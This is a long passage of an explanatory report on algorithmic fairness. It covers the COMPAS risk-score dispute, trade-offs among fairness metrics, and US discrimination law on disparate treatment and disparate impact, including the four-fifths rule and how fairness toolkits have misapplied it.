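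Northpointe, the company that developed COMPAS, replied that these error rates were the wrong test. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) explains that the company's test was whether people with the same label reoffended equally often, whatever their race. COMPAS came close to this for the higher-risk label, where 63% and 59% of the people labeled in the two racial groups reoffended. Another group of critics found that the scores were calibrated by race. ProPublica answered that Northpointe was describing what mattered to its customers, mainly judges, and that the results looked very different to defendants wrongly classified as future criminals.

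Both sides had their arithmetic right. Putting the rounded figures into Chouldechova's identity gives

Black defendants: (0.51 / 0.49) × (0.37 / 0.63) × 0.72 ≈ 0.44

White defendants: (0.39 / 0.61) × (0.41 / 0.59) × 0.52 ≈ 0.23

Given the recorded base rates, a program as imperfect as COMPAS could not have both predictive parity and equal error rates. If it had kept the same PPV in both groups and matched their false positive rates, it would have missed about 70% of the Black defendants who reoffended, instead of 28%. But the developer could have given up predictive parity instead of equal error rates, so this limit does not prove that COMPAS was fair. Chouldechova thinks giving up predictive parity may be better in some cases.

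Chouldechova also tested whether other differences between defendants explained the gap in false positives. Among people who did not reoffend, the odds of a higher-risk label were 2.6 times as high for Black defendants as for white ones. After she adjusted for age, sex, prior offences and the seriousness of the charge, the odds were still 1.72 times as high.

A flaw in the data affected the two sides' evidence differently. *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019) found that ProPublica's dataset included too many people who reoffended. Correcting this lowered the overall reoffending rate from 45.1% to 36.2%. It also changed PPV, which depends on the mix of people who did and did not reoffend. The error rates barely changed, because each is calculated within only one of those groups.

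In *Facets of Disparate Impact*, Briscoe and Gebremedhin (2024) proposed a different measure, an index that compares the share of each group that gets a prediction with the share that has the outcome. COMPAS labelled 59% of Black defendants higher risk, and 51% reoffended. It labelled 35% of white defendants higher risk, and 39% reoffended. They concluded that it was biased. Screener A has no bias by this measure, because it advances exactly as many people from each group as are good. But the index would also be zero if Screener A picked its 300 Black applicants by lottery, so the index can't replace the error rates.

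### When the base rates are wrong

The proofs take the recorded outcomes as given, but the COMPAS records are based on arrests, so they miss crimes that police did not solve. Chouldechova cites FBI statistics showing that police solved 46% of violent crimes and 19.4% of property crimes, so some people counted as not reoffending probably did. In *The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice*, Cofone and Khern-am-nuai (2026) argue that there are no reliable figures on who commits crimes.

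This objection is serious because the metrics would not have to conflict if the true base rates were equal. In the hiring example, suppose 200 of the Black applicants recorded as not good would actually do the job well. Both groups would then have a base rate of 50%, and a better screener could satisfy every group metric. Screener A would look worse than before, because it advances only 300 Black applicants and so finds at most 60% of the 500 good ones, compared with 80% of the good white applicants.

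Faulty records undermine both ProPublica's figures and Northpointe's. If police miss more white offenders than Black ones, some white defendants whom ProPublica counted as false positives did reoffend, so the actual false positive rate for white defendants may be below 23%. Without better records, neither side can be sure how large the racial gaps are.

Cofone and Khern-am-nuai tried to avoid the dispute over base rates by comparing otherwise similar defendants. They estimated, using three methods, that Black defendants' risk scores were 12% to 19% higher than those of comparable people. They interpret this gap as an effect of race itself. That conclusion holds only if they accounted for every other relevant difference, and some of the differences they adjusted for, such as criminal history, may already reflect unequal policing.

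Altering the data so that the recorded base rates match does not reliably solve the problem. *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm* cites a 2026 study in which Sariola and colleagues did this with hiring data. The usual metrics suggested parity, but a disparity of about 10% remained when the researchers used data from audit studies.

True base rates can also change if people respond to the system. *Revisiting Fairness Impossibility with Endogenous Behavior* (Penn and Patty, 2026) analyzes decisions such as fines for breaking a rule. In their model, an institution first equalizes the two groups' error rates, partly by making some decisions at random. It then adjusts the penalties or rewards until both groups comply equally often, so that equalized odds and predictive parity both hold. However, people who receive the same decision may face different penalties depending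 on their group, and the method can't help when people have little control over the outcome, as with many illnesses.

### When risk is spread differently

Error rates can differ even when base rates are equal and everyone faces the same threshold. Suppose half of the white applicants have a 90% chance of being good and the other half have a 10% chance, while half of the Black applicants have a 60% chance and the other half a 40% chance. The base rate is 50% in each group. If the employer knows these chances and advances everyone above 50%, the results are:

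| | White applicants | Black applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Selection rate | 50% | 50% |
| True positive rate | 90% | 60% |
| False positive rate | 10% | 40% |
| PPV | 90% | 60% |

The scores are calibrated, but equalized odds and predictive parity both fail. Corbett-Davies and Goel conclude from cases like this that unequal error rates are poor evidence of discrimination. They usually prefer to estimate each person's risk as accurately as possible and apply the same threshold to everyone. They argue that equalizing error rates can mean treating low-risk members of one group as high-risk, or high-risk members as low-risk.

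However, the spread of risk may depend on what the employer chose to measure. The chances for Black applicants could be bunched near 50% because the employer collected little useful information about them. Corbett-Davies and Goel acknowledge this problem, describing a bank that scores people by neighbourhood and ignores their income and credit history. The bank could deny loans to creditworthy people in poorer areas even if its scores were calibrated by race. Unequal error rates give an auditor a reason to check what information the system uses, though they don't prove that useful information was left out.

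### When the metrics only nearly agree

The impossibility results concern exact equality, which few organisations need. Bell, Bynum and colleagues (2023), in *The Possibility of Fairness*, found many possible combinations in which error rates and PPVs differ by no more than 5 points between groups. This was often true even when base rates differed by as much as 20 points, as they do for Screener A.

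For example, suppose a more accurate screener advances 80% of good white applicants and 10% of other white applicants, along with 85% of good Black applicants and 5% of other Black applicants. The PPVs are about 89% and 88%, so the groups differ by no more than 5 points in true positive rate, false positive rate or PPV. But the false positive rate for white applicants is twice the rate for Black applicants, and whether that is acceptable depends on the consequences of a false positive.

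Bell and colleagues also searched five real datasets for groups of people that a model could select while keeping all three gaps small. They often found such groups, but their search used the true outcomes, which a developer doesn't have when making predictions. The results therefore don't show that a developer could find these groups in advance.

Kleinberg and colleagues proved that approximate fairness has limits too. As the permitted gaps shrink towards zero, either the base rates must become nearly equal or prediction must become nearly perfect. Matsui Smola and Smola calculated a lower limit on the combined violations of demographic parity and equalized odds. The gap in selection rates, plus the larger of the gaps in true positive rates (TPR) and false positive rates (FPR), must be at least the difference in base rates multiplied by (TPR − FPR). If base rates are 50% and 30%, and a screener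 advances 80% of good applicants and 20% of the others in each group, that sum is at least 12 percentage points.

They also proved that no finite list of metrics can certify a system as fair, because whenever the two groups' data differ, some further metric will detect the difference. But they define unfairness so broadly that it includes differences that may not harm anyone.

Gaps can also shrink while treatment gets worse. Of Screener A's gaps in true positive rate, false positive rate and PPV, the largest is about 11 points, in the false positive rate. Suppose the employer still advances 300 Black applicants, but 216 of them are good instead of 240. The true positive rate for Black applicants falls to 72%, the false positive rate rises to 12%, and PPV falls to 72%. Each is now 8 points from the white figure, so the largest gap has shrunk, but the employer rejects 24 more good Black applicants.

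## What must be shown to prove race discrimination in US law?

A person can prove race discrimination by showing that someone treated them differently because of race, which is called disparate treatment. Under some laws, it is also discrimination if a neutral practice disproportionately harms a racial group without justification, which is called disparate impact. Courts developed most of the rules for both kinds of claim in employment cases under Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964.

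### How plaintiffs prove intent

Title VII bars employers from refusing to hire people "because of" their race (U.S. Code, *§ 2000e–2*). Courts look at the employer's motive, which need not be hostile. An employer that keeps Black staff out of one branch to spare them rude customers has still treated them differently because of race.

Since 1991, a plaintiff has only had to prove that race was "a motivating factor" in a decision, so an employer breaks the law if it rejects an applicant partly for a low typing score and partly for being Black. An employer that proves it would have rejected the applicant anyway can avoid paying damages, but it has still broken the law. Business necessity is not a defence to intentional discrimination.

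Few employers admit to such a motive, so plaintiffs usually rely on indirect evidence. A guide for judges from the Federal Judicial Center (2012) deals separately with individual claims, cases of mixed motives and claims by classes of workers. Individuals often use a method from *McDonnell Douglas v. Green* (1973). Applicants first show that they were qualified and that the employer rejected them but kept looking for people with similar qualifications. The employer must then give a lawful reason for the rejection, and the applicant must prove that this reason is a pretext for discrimination. The applicant bears the burden of persuasion throughout, as the Supreme Court noted in *Wards Cove Packing Co. v. Atonio* (1989), and so loses if the evidence is evenly balanced.

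A class of workers can use statistics to prove discrimination. If 40% of the qualified people in a city are Black but only 5% of the people an employer hired over ten years were Black, a court may infer that the employer chose by race.

Courts draw similar inferences when someone accuses a government of violating the Constitution. In *Washington v. Davis* (1976), excerpted in the legal teaching collection Open Casebook, the Supreme Court said that judges may infer a discriminatory purpose from all the relevant facts, including a law's heavier effect on one race. But a neutral explanation can defeat the claim. In *Mullin v. Doe* (2026), Haitian and Venezuelan families challenged the end of their protection from deportation. According to Caldwell, Duggins-Clay and Lyons (2026), writing for an education advocacy group, the Supreme Court held that the families could not prove discriminatory intent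 because the government had offered a race-neutral reason.

### Why intent is hard to find in a model

Suppose a call centre's screening model rejects a Black applicant, who asks why. The company truthfully replies that the applicant's score was below the threshold. It would give a white applicant with that score the same reason, so there may be no pretext to expose. Statistics could show that the model favours white applicants, but not that anyone at the company wanted it to.

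It would be easier to prove intent if the company had given the model each applicant's race and let it score people differently on that basis. If the model uses a proxy for race, intent depends on why someone used the proxy. If a lender's managers add postcode to a model to keep out Black borrowers, that is disparate treatment, even though race appears nowhere in the data. If training gives postcode a large weight only because it predicts default, a plaintiff would struggle to prove intent. In *Texas Department of Housing and Community Affairs v. Inclusive Communities Project* (2015), the Supreme Court wrote that if a property appraiser considered a neighbourhood's schools, one could not say the appraiser had acted because of race.

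The case is harder when the managers learn that postcode shuts out many Black borrowers and keep using it because it reduces losses. In *Personnel Administrator v. Feeney* (1979), a constitutional case about sex discrimination, the Supreme Court held that a discriminatory purpose means acting because of the harm to a group, not merely in spite of it. Knowing about the disparity does not by itself prove such a purpose, though it can be evidence of one. According to *Wards Cove*, an employer also undermines its claim to a neutral motive if it refuses an equally effective alternative with a smaller racial effect.

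Language models raise a different problem because they can react to a name directly, as GPT-3.5-turbo did in the hiring audit by Gao and colleagues. A Black candidate who lost an interview this way could argue that the loss was literally "because of" race. The employer would answer that it had no racial motive and did not know the model responded to names this way. That answer would be weaker if the employer had run the same audit, seen the result and kept using the model.

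The Supreme Court is about to consider how much harm a plaintiff must show when a neutral rule allegedly has a racial purpose. The case concerns school admissions in Montgomery County, Maryland. Roper, Kieser and colleagues asked in their *Petition for Writ of Certiorari* (2026) whether plaintiffs must prove a disparate impact before a court may consider evidence of intent. On October 19, 2026, the U.S. Supreme Court (2026) agreed to decide a narrower question, whether plaintiffs must show that the targeted group made up a smaller share of admitted students than of applicants.

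For example, suppose a group makes up 30% of a school's applicants and wins 50% of the places. Officials change the criteria to cut the group's share of places to 30%, and succeed. If the law requires a group's share of places to be lower than its share of applicants, the group has no claim, even if emails prove that the officials meant to reduce its share. Law360's *Justices Poised To Scrutinize Bias Test Disfavored By Trump* notes that the decision could also affect employment law.

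### The three steps of disparate impact

A disparate impact claim does not require proof of motive. The Supreme Court first recognised such claims in *Griggs v. Duke Power* (1971), and the opinion, available on FindLaw, shows how they work.

Duke Power had 95 employees at a power plant in North Carolina, 14 of them Black. Until Title VII took effect on July 2, 1965, the company openly kept Black workers in its Labor department, where the best-paid jobs paid less than the worst-paid jobs in the all-white operating departments. When it ended that policy in 1965, it required a high school diploma for a transfer out of Labor. New employees who wanted to work outside Labor also had to pass two aptitude tests. That September, the company began letting existing employees without a diploma transfer if they passed a general intelligence test (the Wonderlic) and a test of mechanical comprehension (the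 Bennett).

Thirteen of the Black employees sued. The company paid two-thirds of the tuition for employees who went back to finish high school, and the lower courts found that it had not adopted these requirements in order to discriminate. The Supreme Court accepted that finding and still ruled for the workers, without dissent.

**Step 1: the plaintiff shows that a practice causes a disparity.** The plaintiff has to identify a particular practice and prove that it causes a significant racial disparity. The *Griggs* opinion gives these figures for people who met each requirement:

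| Requirement | White | Black | Where the figures come from |
|---|---|---|---|
| High school diploma | 34% | 12% | Men in North Carolina, 1960 census |
| Tests including the Wonderlic and Bennett | 58% | 6% | An EEOC decision in another case |

White men were nearly three times as likely as Black men to have the diploma, and white test-takers were nearly ten times as likely as Black test-takers to pass. The Court traced the difference to the inferior education that Black people had received in segregated schools.

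None of these figures came from Duke Power's own applicants. In *Wards Cove*, the Supreme Court later held that courts should generally compare the people in the job with the people in the labour market who are qualified for it. Plaintiffs may use general population figures if these accurately reflect the qualified pool. In the airline example, 40% of 1,000 white applicants and 25% of 1,000 Black applicants hold a pilot's licence, so Black people make up about 38% of the licence holders. If they also make up 38% of the pilots hired, the airline's choices among licence holders show no disparity, and a plaintiff would have to challenge the licence requirement itself. Whether a disparity is large enough is partly a statistical question, and the four-fifths rule is one rough guide.

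The plaintiff also has to link the disparity to a specific stage of the process. Suppose Screener A advances 500 white and 300 Black applicants, and interviewers then hire 60 people from each group. A Black applicant whom the screener rejected can still challenge the screener, because the Supreme Court held in *Connecticut v. Teal* (1982) that a balanced final result does not excuse a discriminatory stage. If the screener had advanced equal numbers and the interviewers had then hired mostly white applicants, a claim against the screener would fail.

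Under an exception in Title VII, a court may treat a decision as a single practice if its parts cannot be separated for analysis. A plaintiff challenging a model with hundreds of interacting features could argue that the whole model is one practice, since nobody could say how many rejections each feature caused.

**In step 2, the employer must prove business necessity.** It must show that the practice is "job related for the position in question and consistent with business necessity". Duke Power failed because it had never properly studied whether diplomas or test scores predicted good work. A vice president testified that the company thought the requirements would improve its workforce. White employees without diplomas who were hired before the diploma rule were still doing their jobs well. Non-graduates made up nearly the same share of white employees promoted in 1965 and 1966 as they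 did of the white workforce.

The company also pointed out that Title VII allows any "professionally developed ability test" that an employer does not design, intend or use to discriminate. The Court accepted the EEOC's view that this covers only job-related tests. Under the EEOC guideline the opinion quotes, a test is not justified just because a self-described testing expert wrote it. An employer that buys screening software today would have the same problem if its only defence was the vendor's reputation. Burrows (2026), a former chair of the EEOC, applies the rule to AI in *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age*, and argues that the law's test for any screening device is whether it measures what the job requires.

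A test that rejects far more Black than white applicants remains lawful at this step if the employer proves that it measures ability to do the job. *Griggs* did not require employers to hire less qualified people or give up testing.

**Step 3: the plaintiff offers an alternative.** The plaintiff can still win by showing that a less discriminatory alternative would serve the employer's needs and that the employer refuses to adopt it. The Court never reached this step in *Griggs*, because Duke Power had already lost at step 2. Suppose the company had proved that scores on its written mechanical test predicted good work. The workers would still have won if they had shown that a practical exercise with the plant's own equipment predicted it equally well, cost no more and passed many more Black applicants, and Duke Power had refused to adopt it.

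### How the rules changed after Griggs

Under *Washington v. Davis*, a plaintiff who claims that the government discriminated in violation of the Constitution must prove a discriminatory purpose, not just a disparate impact. According to the summary of the Supreme Court's opinion (1976), two Black men rejected by the police department in Washington, D.C. challenged its hiring procedures, including a written test of verbal skill. The Court held that a government act does not violate the Constitution "solely because it has a racially disproportionate impact" (quoted in *Washington v. Davis, 426 U.S. 229 (1976)*). Someone whom police wrongly question because of a false face match would therefore have no equal protection claim based only on the software's higher error rate for Black people. Rejected police applicants can now also sue under Title VII, which Congress extended to government employers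 in 1972, after the two men had applied.

*Wards Cove* made Title VII cases harder for plaintiffs to win. Non-white workers at Alaskan salmon canneries complained that the better-paid jobs went mostly to white people. The Court ruled, 5–4, that at step 2 an employer had only to produce evidence of a business justification. The plaintiff then had to persuade the court that this justification was inadequate. The majority argued that a heavier burden on employers would push them towards racial quotas. Justice Blackmun's dissent objected that the majority also required separate statistical proof for each practice, even where such proof was impossible.

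Congress reversed the rule on business necessity in the Civil Rights Act of 1991. One stated purpose, quoted in Open Casebook, was to restore the concept as the Court had understood it before *Wards Cove*. The Act put the three steps into the text of Title VII and placed the burden of persuasion at step 2 on the employer. If a company offers a study linking its screening scores to job performance, and the plaintiff's expert raises equally convincing doubts, the company now loses, though it would have won under *Wards Cove*.

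The Act also at least partly answered a long-running complaint that the Court had invented disparate impact. Morenoff (2026) objects that *Griggs* cited only one provision of Title VII, in a footnote with no explanation. That provision forbids employers to classify workers in ways that "adversely affect" them because of race, and the Court has since said these words refer to consequences. Justice Thomas still argued in 2015 that *Griggs* had misread the statute, according to the Federalist Society. In *Title VII Disparate Impact Liability Makes Almost Everything Presumptively Illegal*, Heriot objects on practical grounds that nearly every job qualification has a disparate impact on some group, so employers have to be ready to justify almost anything they do. This objection has force at step 1, but an employer can still win at step 2 with good evidence that a requirement matters.

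*Alexander v. Sandoval* (2001) limited who can sue under Title VI of the 1964 Act, which covers programmes that receive federal money. According to the summary of the opinion, section 601 prohibits discrimination and section 602 lets federal agencies issue regulations to enforce that ban. Some of those regulations prohibited disparate impact. Martha Sandoval challenged Alabama's policy of giving its driving licence examination only in English. The Court held 5–4 that private individuals cannot sue to enforce the disparate impact regulations, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Private Actions to Sue for Civil Rights Violations in Federally Assisted Programs*. It assumed for this case that the regulations were valid, according to Coffield Law's *Alexander v. Sandoval*. Under the Court's holding, a Black patient passed over by the hospital program that predicted spending instead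 of illness could not sue for disparate impact under Title VI, even if the hospital received federal money.

*Inclusive Communities* extended disparate impact to housing. A Texas non-profit group argued that a state agency was reinforcing segregation by approving too many tax credits for low-income housing in mostly Black areas. From 1999 to 2008, the agency approved credits for 49.7% of the proposed units for non-elderly people in areas less than 10% white, and for 37.4% in areas at least 90% white. The Court ruled 5–4 that the Fair Housing Act covers disparate impact. The Act forbids people to "otherwise make unavailable" a home because of race, and the Court read that phrase as referring to results. But a plaintiff must also show that a policy caused the statistical disparity, and the Court called for "robust causality" to keep defendants from resorting to quotas.

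*Pleading for Housing Justice* (Morris-Sammons, 2025) argues that the causation requirement has since made housing claims harder to win, partly because courts ignore how past segregation shapes the effects of present policies. A tenant-screening score is at least an identifiable policy, and an expert with access to the software could test whether it causes the disparity.

The executive branch now rejects much of this doctrine. Bloomberg Government's *DOJ Unintentional Bias Memo Confounds Employers on Hiring Tests* (2026) reports that the Justice Department and the EEOC stopped using disparate impact after a 2025 executive order. On June 9, 2026, the department's Office of Legal Counsel (2026) issued an opinion that the doctrine is unconstitutional as the EEOC applies it, while acknowledging that Congress had acquiesced in *Griggs* in 1991. Kim and Johnson reply that the opinion misdescribes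 how the burdens of proof work, according to Legal Theory Blog's *Kim & Johnson on the Constitutionality of Disparate Impact* (2026). The National Law Review's *DOJ Concludes EEOC Disparate-Impact Guidelines Violate the Constitution* (2026) notes that the opinion did not change Title VII or end private lawsuits.

### Which law applies to which decision

| Field | Main law | Who can sue | Source of disparate impact |
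|---|---|---|---|
| Employment | Title VII | Workers and applicants, after filing a charge with the EEOC; the EEOC; the Justice Department (state and local employers) | The Supreme Court in 1971, then the text since 1991 |
| Housing | Fair Housing Act | People and organisations harmed; the federal government | The Supreme Court's reading of the text in 2015 |
| Credit | Equal Credit Opportunity Act | Credit applicants; federal regulators; the Justice Department | Historically a regulation and lower courts; not stated in the text |
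| Federally funded programmes | Title VI | People harmed, but only for intentional discrimination; the federal government | Agency regulations, where they include it |
| Government action | The Constitution's guarantee of equal protection | People harmed | None; *Washington v. Davis* requires a discriminatory purpose |

More than one law can apply to the same decision. The Fair Housing Act also covers home loans, so a Black applicant rejected for a mortgage by a bank's model can rely on *Inclusive Communities*. If the model rejects the same person for a car loan, only the Equal Credit Opportunity Act is likely to apply. Its main ban on discrimination has no phrase like the Fair Housing Act's "otherwise make unavailable", so a lender can more easily contest a disparate impact claim.

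## Where do fairness metrics and legal tests come apart?

A fairness metric reduces a set of decisions to a number, which can serve as evidence in a US court but rarely settles a case. The court considers in turn what caused a disparity, whether the employer can justify it and whether a better alternative exists. Even at the first step, the court may count different people than the software did, or look at a different stage of hiring. Fairness metrics and the law overlap most often in the four-fifths rule, which many developers mistake for the legal definition of disparate impact.

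### What the four-fifths rule says

The rule compares each group's selection rate with that of the most successful group:

impact ratio = group's selection rate / highest group's selection rate

Under the Code of Federal Regulations (2024), federal enforcement agencies generally treat a ratio of selection rates below 0.8 as evidence of adverse impact, meaning a disparity that the employer may have to justify. Screener A advances 30% of Black applicants and 50% of white applicants, so its ratio is 0.6.

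Under the same provision, a smaller difference can still count as adverse impact if it is significant "in both statistical and practical terms", or if the employer discouraged one group from applying. A larger difference may not count if it rests on small numbers and isn't statistically significant, or if special recruiting brought in an unusual set of candidates. Watkins and Chen (2024) point out in *The four-fifths rule is not disparate impact* that, according to the agencies' official questions and answers, the rule is "not intended as a legal definition". It was a way to direct enforcers to the most serious gaps at a time when the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC) faced up to 80,000 investigations a year.

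The four-fifths rule's present federal wording dates from 1978, when four agencies adopted the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures. Some computer science papers trace the rule to *Griggs v. Duke Power* (1971), but that opinion contains no such threshold. The confusion may come from the Guidelines' introduction in the Federal Register (1978), which cites *Griggs* for the broader principle that a practice with an adverse impact is illegal unless business necessity justifies it.

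The rule is older than the Guidelines. Watkins and Chen found the earliest version in California guidance from 1972, and the earliest federal version in a 1974 memo that made it a trigger for closer scrutiny by the office overseeing federal contractors. They found no official explanation for the 80% threshold. By one account they quote, the California drafters wanted a significance test, but the state's enforcement staff could not have run one. Some drafters favoured 70% and others 90%, so they compromised on 80%.

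### Are the 1978 Guidelines still in force?

In autumn 2026 the Guidelines were still part of federal regulations, but the agencies responsible for them were abandoning them. On June 9, the Office of Legal Counsel's *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026) called them unconstitutional but acknowledged that they were "still in effect today".

In its opinion, the Office of Legal Counsel mainly criticises the rules on validation studies, which an employer must produce once a test shows an adverse impact. An employer that defends a test with data on job performance must document 34 "essential" items. The Office argues that this goes far beyond what Title VII requires and pushes employers to adjust their results by race instead. It also objects that employers cannot tell whether they need a study without first analysing their decisions by race.

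Several agencies have since acted:

- The Department of Labor's *Rescission of Executive Order 11246 Implementing Regulations* (2026) repealed that department's own copy of the Guidelines, which covered federal contractors, from October 26. The repeal does not affect other agencies.
- The Office of Personnel Management (OPM) removed references to the Guidelines from its rules for federal hiring, but still requires hiring practices to be job-related.
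- The EEOC listed the Guidelines for repeal in its plans for the coming year, according to the National Law Review's *The EEOC's Regulatory Agenda* (2026). It then sent a proposal to the White House for review, as Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reports.

The government has not been entirely consistent. DirectEmployers (2026), an employers' association, reports that the White House's regulatory office renewed approval of the Guidelines' record-keeping duties without change. Even after a repeal, private plaintiffs suing under Title VII could offer the same ratio as evidence.

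### A large ratio can be chance, and a small gap can be real

An impact ratio doesn't account for how many people the employer considered. Suppose an employer selects 5 of 10 white applicants and 3 of 10 Black applicants. The ratio is 0.6, the same as Screener A's. But if the employer had chosen the eight people by lottery, one group would have had at least two more people selected than the other about 65% of the time. Every such result would violate the four-fifths rule, because only a 4–4 split satisfies it here.

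A significance test takes the numbers into account. One common version is

z = (p₁ − p₂) / √[p(1 − p)(1/n₁ + 1/n₂)]

where p₁ and p₂ are the two selection rates, n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of applicants and p is the selection rate for everyone together. The result, z, measures the gap in standard errors, the typical size of a chance difference. In *Castaneda v. Partida* (1977), the Supreme Court said that a gap of more than two or three standard deviations makes chance a doubtful explanation.

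| | White selected | Black selected | Ratio | z | 95% range for the ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small employer | 5 of 10 | 3 of 10 | 0.60 | 0.9 | 0.19 to 1.86 |
| Large employer | 50,000 of 100,000 | 45,000 of 100,000 | 0.90 | 22.4 | 0.89 to 0.91 |
| Screener A | 500 of 1,000 | 300 of 1,000 | 0.60 | 9.1 | 0.54 to 0.67 |

The small employer fails the four-fifths rule, but its gap could easily be due to chance. The large employer passes, although chance cannot explain its gap and 5,000 fewer Black applicants advance than would at equal rates. Screener A fails both the four-fifths rule and the test of statistical significance.

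Statistical significance has the opposite weakness to the ratio, because with enough applicants almost any gap becomes significant. With 100,000 people in each group, a gap of half a percentage point is significant. Some lawyers and statisticians therefore also want proof of practical significance, meaning that the gap is big enough to matter.

In *Jones v. City of Boston* (2014), a federal appeals court refused to require that extra proof. Boston's police department tested officers' hair for drugs, and about 1.3% of Black officers and cadets tested positive for cocaine, compared with just under 0.3% of white ones. The ratio of pass rates was about 0.99, far above 0.8. But Black officers failed more than four times as often, and a failure could cost them their jobs. Watkins and Chen point out that the ratio of rejection rates usually indicates a different degree of disparity than the ratio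 of selection rates. Screener A rejects Black applicants at 1.4 times the rate of white applicants, which sounds milder than a selection ratio of 0.6.

Watkins and Chen also say that courts give significance tests more weight than the four-fifths rule, and that even respected tests can disagree on the same data. But they overstate when they say that only regulators use the rule, and only outside court. The Supreme Court cited it in *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), where minority firefighters passed promotion exams at about half the white rate. The Court explained that a large disparity alone would not have made the city liable.

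In *Title VII and AI* (2023), the EEOC told employers that the four-fifths rule applied to AI hiring tools but that passing it did not guarantee compliance with Title VII. The agency removed the guidance from its website in January 2025.

### How the rule became a "disparate impact" metric

In 2015, the computer scientists Feldman and colleagues turned the rule into a formula for any dataset with two groups and a yes-or-no outcome. A dataset "has disparate impact" if

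P(selected | minority) / P(selected | majority) ≤ 0.8

Watkins and Chen trace the steps from the guideline to this formula and find several mistakes. The formula turns what enforcement agencies will generally regard as evidence into the definition of a violation. It applies a guideline about employment to any setting. It also compares one minority with the majority, whereas the guideline compares every group with the most successful one.

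The choice of comparison group can reverse the result. Suppose an employer selects 60% of Asian applicants, 40% of white applicants and 36% of Black applicants. The guideline uses the Asian rate as the benchmark, so the ratio is 0.6 for Black applicants and 0.67 for white applicants. If white applicants are the majority, the formula uses their rate instead, and the ratio for Black applicants is 0.9, which passes. If a developer merges equal numbers of Asian and Black applicants into one "non-white" group, the ratio rises to 1.2, which hides the low rate for Black applicants.

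Software spread the formula widely. By February 2022, people had downloaded the free fairness toolkits in Watkins and Chen's survey at least 600,000 times. One of them, Audit-AI, described the 80% threshold as a legal requirement that the EEOC enforces. Another, Aequitas, also applied the threshold to false positive rates, which the guideline never mentions. A commercial tool for monitoring mortgages used the threshold too, although the US fair lending regulations don't. Microsoft's Fairlearn left out both the name "disparate impact" and the threshold, but Watkins and Chen found a data scientist who wanted a threshold in Fairlearn and took the 80% figure from another toolkit.

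A developer who treats a ratio of 0.8 as a target can reach it without improving the system. Screener A would need to advance 400 Black applicants instead of 300. If the employer picked the extra 100 at random from the 700 Black applicants it had rejected, only about nine of them would be good. The employer would still miss most of the good applicants it had rejected before, and choosing people by race in this way could itself be disparate treatment.

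### Who belongs in the comparison?

A selection rate is a share of some pool of people. A fairness toolkit uses whatever rows are in its dataset as that pool, but the parties to a lawsuit often argue in court over which pool to use.

Suppose the job at Screener A's company requires two years' experience, which 800 of the white applicants and 500 of the Black applicants have. The screener advances only applicants with that experience. Another 500 Black people with the right skills saw the requirement and never applied.

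| Pool | White rate | Black rate | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone who applied | 500 of 1,000 (50%) | 300 of 1,000 (30%) | 0.60 |
| Applicants with two years' experience | 500 of 800 (62.5%) | 300 of 500 (60%) | 0.96 |
| Applicants plus those who were put off | 500 of 1,000 (50%) | 300 of 1,500 (20%) | 0.40 |

The employer would argue for the second row, since people without the experience could not do the job. The gap in that pool is also small enough to be due to chance. The plaintiff would reply that nobody has shown the job needs two years' experience. If that is right, the requirement is the practice being challenged, and leaving out everyone who fails it would hide the disparity it causes. The choice of pool can therefore partly decide whether the requirement is justified before the court considers that question.

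Courts have no single rule for choosing the comparison pool. In an earlier version of the paper on the four-fifths rule, Watkins, McKenna and Chen (2022) say that a 2019 case against Edgewood Management failed because the pool was too broad. They also cite *Mandala v. NTT Data* (2020) to show that figures for the general population are sometimes acceptable, although the plaintiffs in that case lost. The plaintiffs were two Black men whose job offers the company had withdrawn because of felony convictions, and they relied on national figures showing that Black Americans have more convictions. The appeals court ruled that they had given no reason to think those figures held for people with the education and skills for these jobs.

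### A balanced total does not excuse a biased step

A metric calculated on final results can also miss a disparity earlier in the process. In *Connecticut v. Teal* (1982), state employees who wanted promotion to supervisor first had to pass a written exam, and the state then chose from those who passed.

| | Black candidates | White candidates | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Took the exam | 48 | 259 | |
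| Passed | 26 (54%) | 206 (80%) | 0.68 |
| Promoted | 11 (23%) | 35 (14%) | 1.70 |

Four Black employees who had failed the exam sued. The state pointed to the last row, which showed that Black candidates had done better than white candidates overall. The Supreme Court ruled 5–4 that this was no defence. The majority reasoned that Title VII protects each person's opportunity to compete, so promoting other Black employees did not help the four whom the exam had excluded. The dissenters argued that if plaintiffs can use group statistics to prove disparate impact, an employer should be able to use the group's final results to defend itself. The ruling did not make the exam illegal, because the state could still try to prove that it was job-related.

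The Guidelines take a different approach to enforcement. Under the Code of Federal Regulations, if the overall process shows no adverse impact, agencies should examine its separate components only in certain situations. An agency could therefore take no action against an employer that a rejected applicant could still sue. Someone auditing a hiring system with a screener, a video interview and a final ranking would need a ratio for each stage, as well as one for the people hired.

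### Do unequal error rates have a legal counterpart?

No general rule of US discrimination law requires equal error rates. At the first step of a disparate impact case, courts usually compare how often each group got the opportunity, without considering who deserved it.

Suppose a different screener advances 400 of 1,000 applicants from each group, and 500 in each group are good. It advances 360 of the good white applicants (72%) but only 240 of the good Black applicants (48%). The impact ratio is 1, so a disparate impact claim would probably fail at the first step despite this gap.

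A plaintiff could ask the court to narrow the pool to good applicants. The selection rate within that pool is the true positive rate, so the impact ratio becomes 48/72, or 0.67, and the screener fails the four-fifths rule. Narrowing the pool would also help the company that uses Screener A, whose true positive rate is 80% for both groups. But courts normally define a qualified pool by things an employer can check in advance, such as a licence, rather than by how people later perform. Using performance records at the first step would also assume the employer's ratings are fair before the employer had proved anything about them.

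Accuracy matters more at the second step, where the employer has to justify the practice. Under the Guidelines, the employer can do this with data showing that the test predicts, or correlates significantly with, important parts of the work. In Screener A's table, the correlation between being good and advancing is 0.67, where 1 is perfect. That is very high for a hiring test, so the employer could fail both the four-fifths rule and the significance test and still have a strong defence, provided the ratings are sound.

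Another provision of the Guidelines is closer to a fairness metric. It says that a test may be unfair if one group scores lower and the difference "is not reflected" in a measure of job performance. Based on the employer's records, Screener A would satisfy this provision, because its selection rates of 50% and 30% match each group's share of good applicants.

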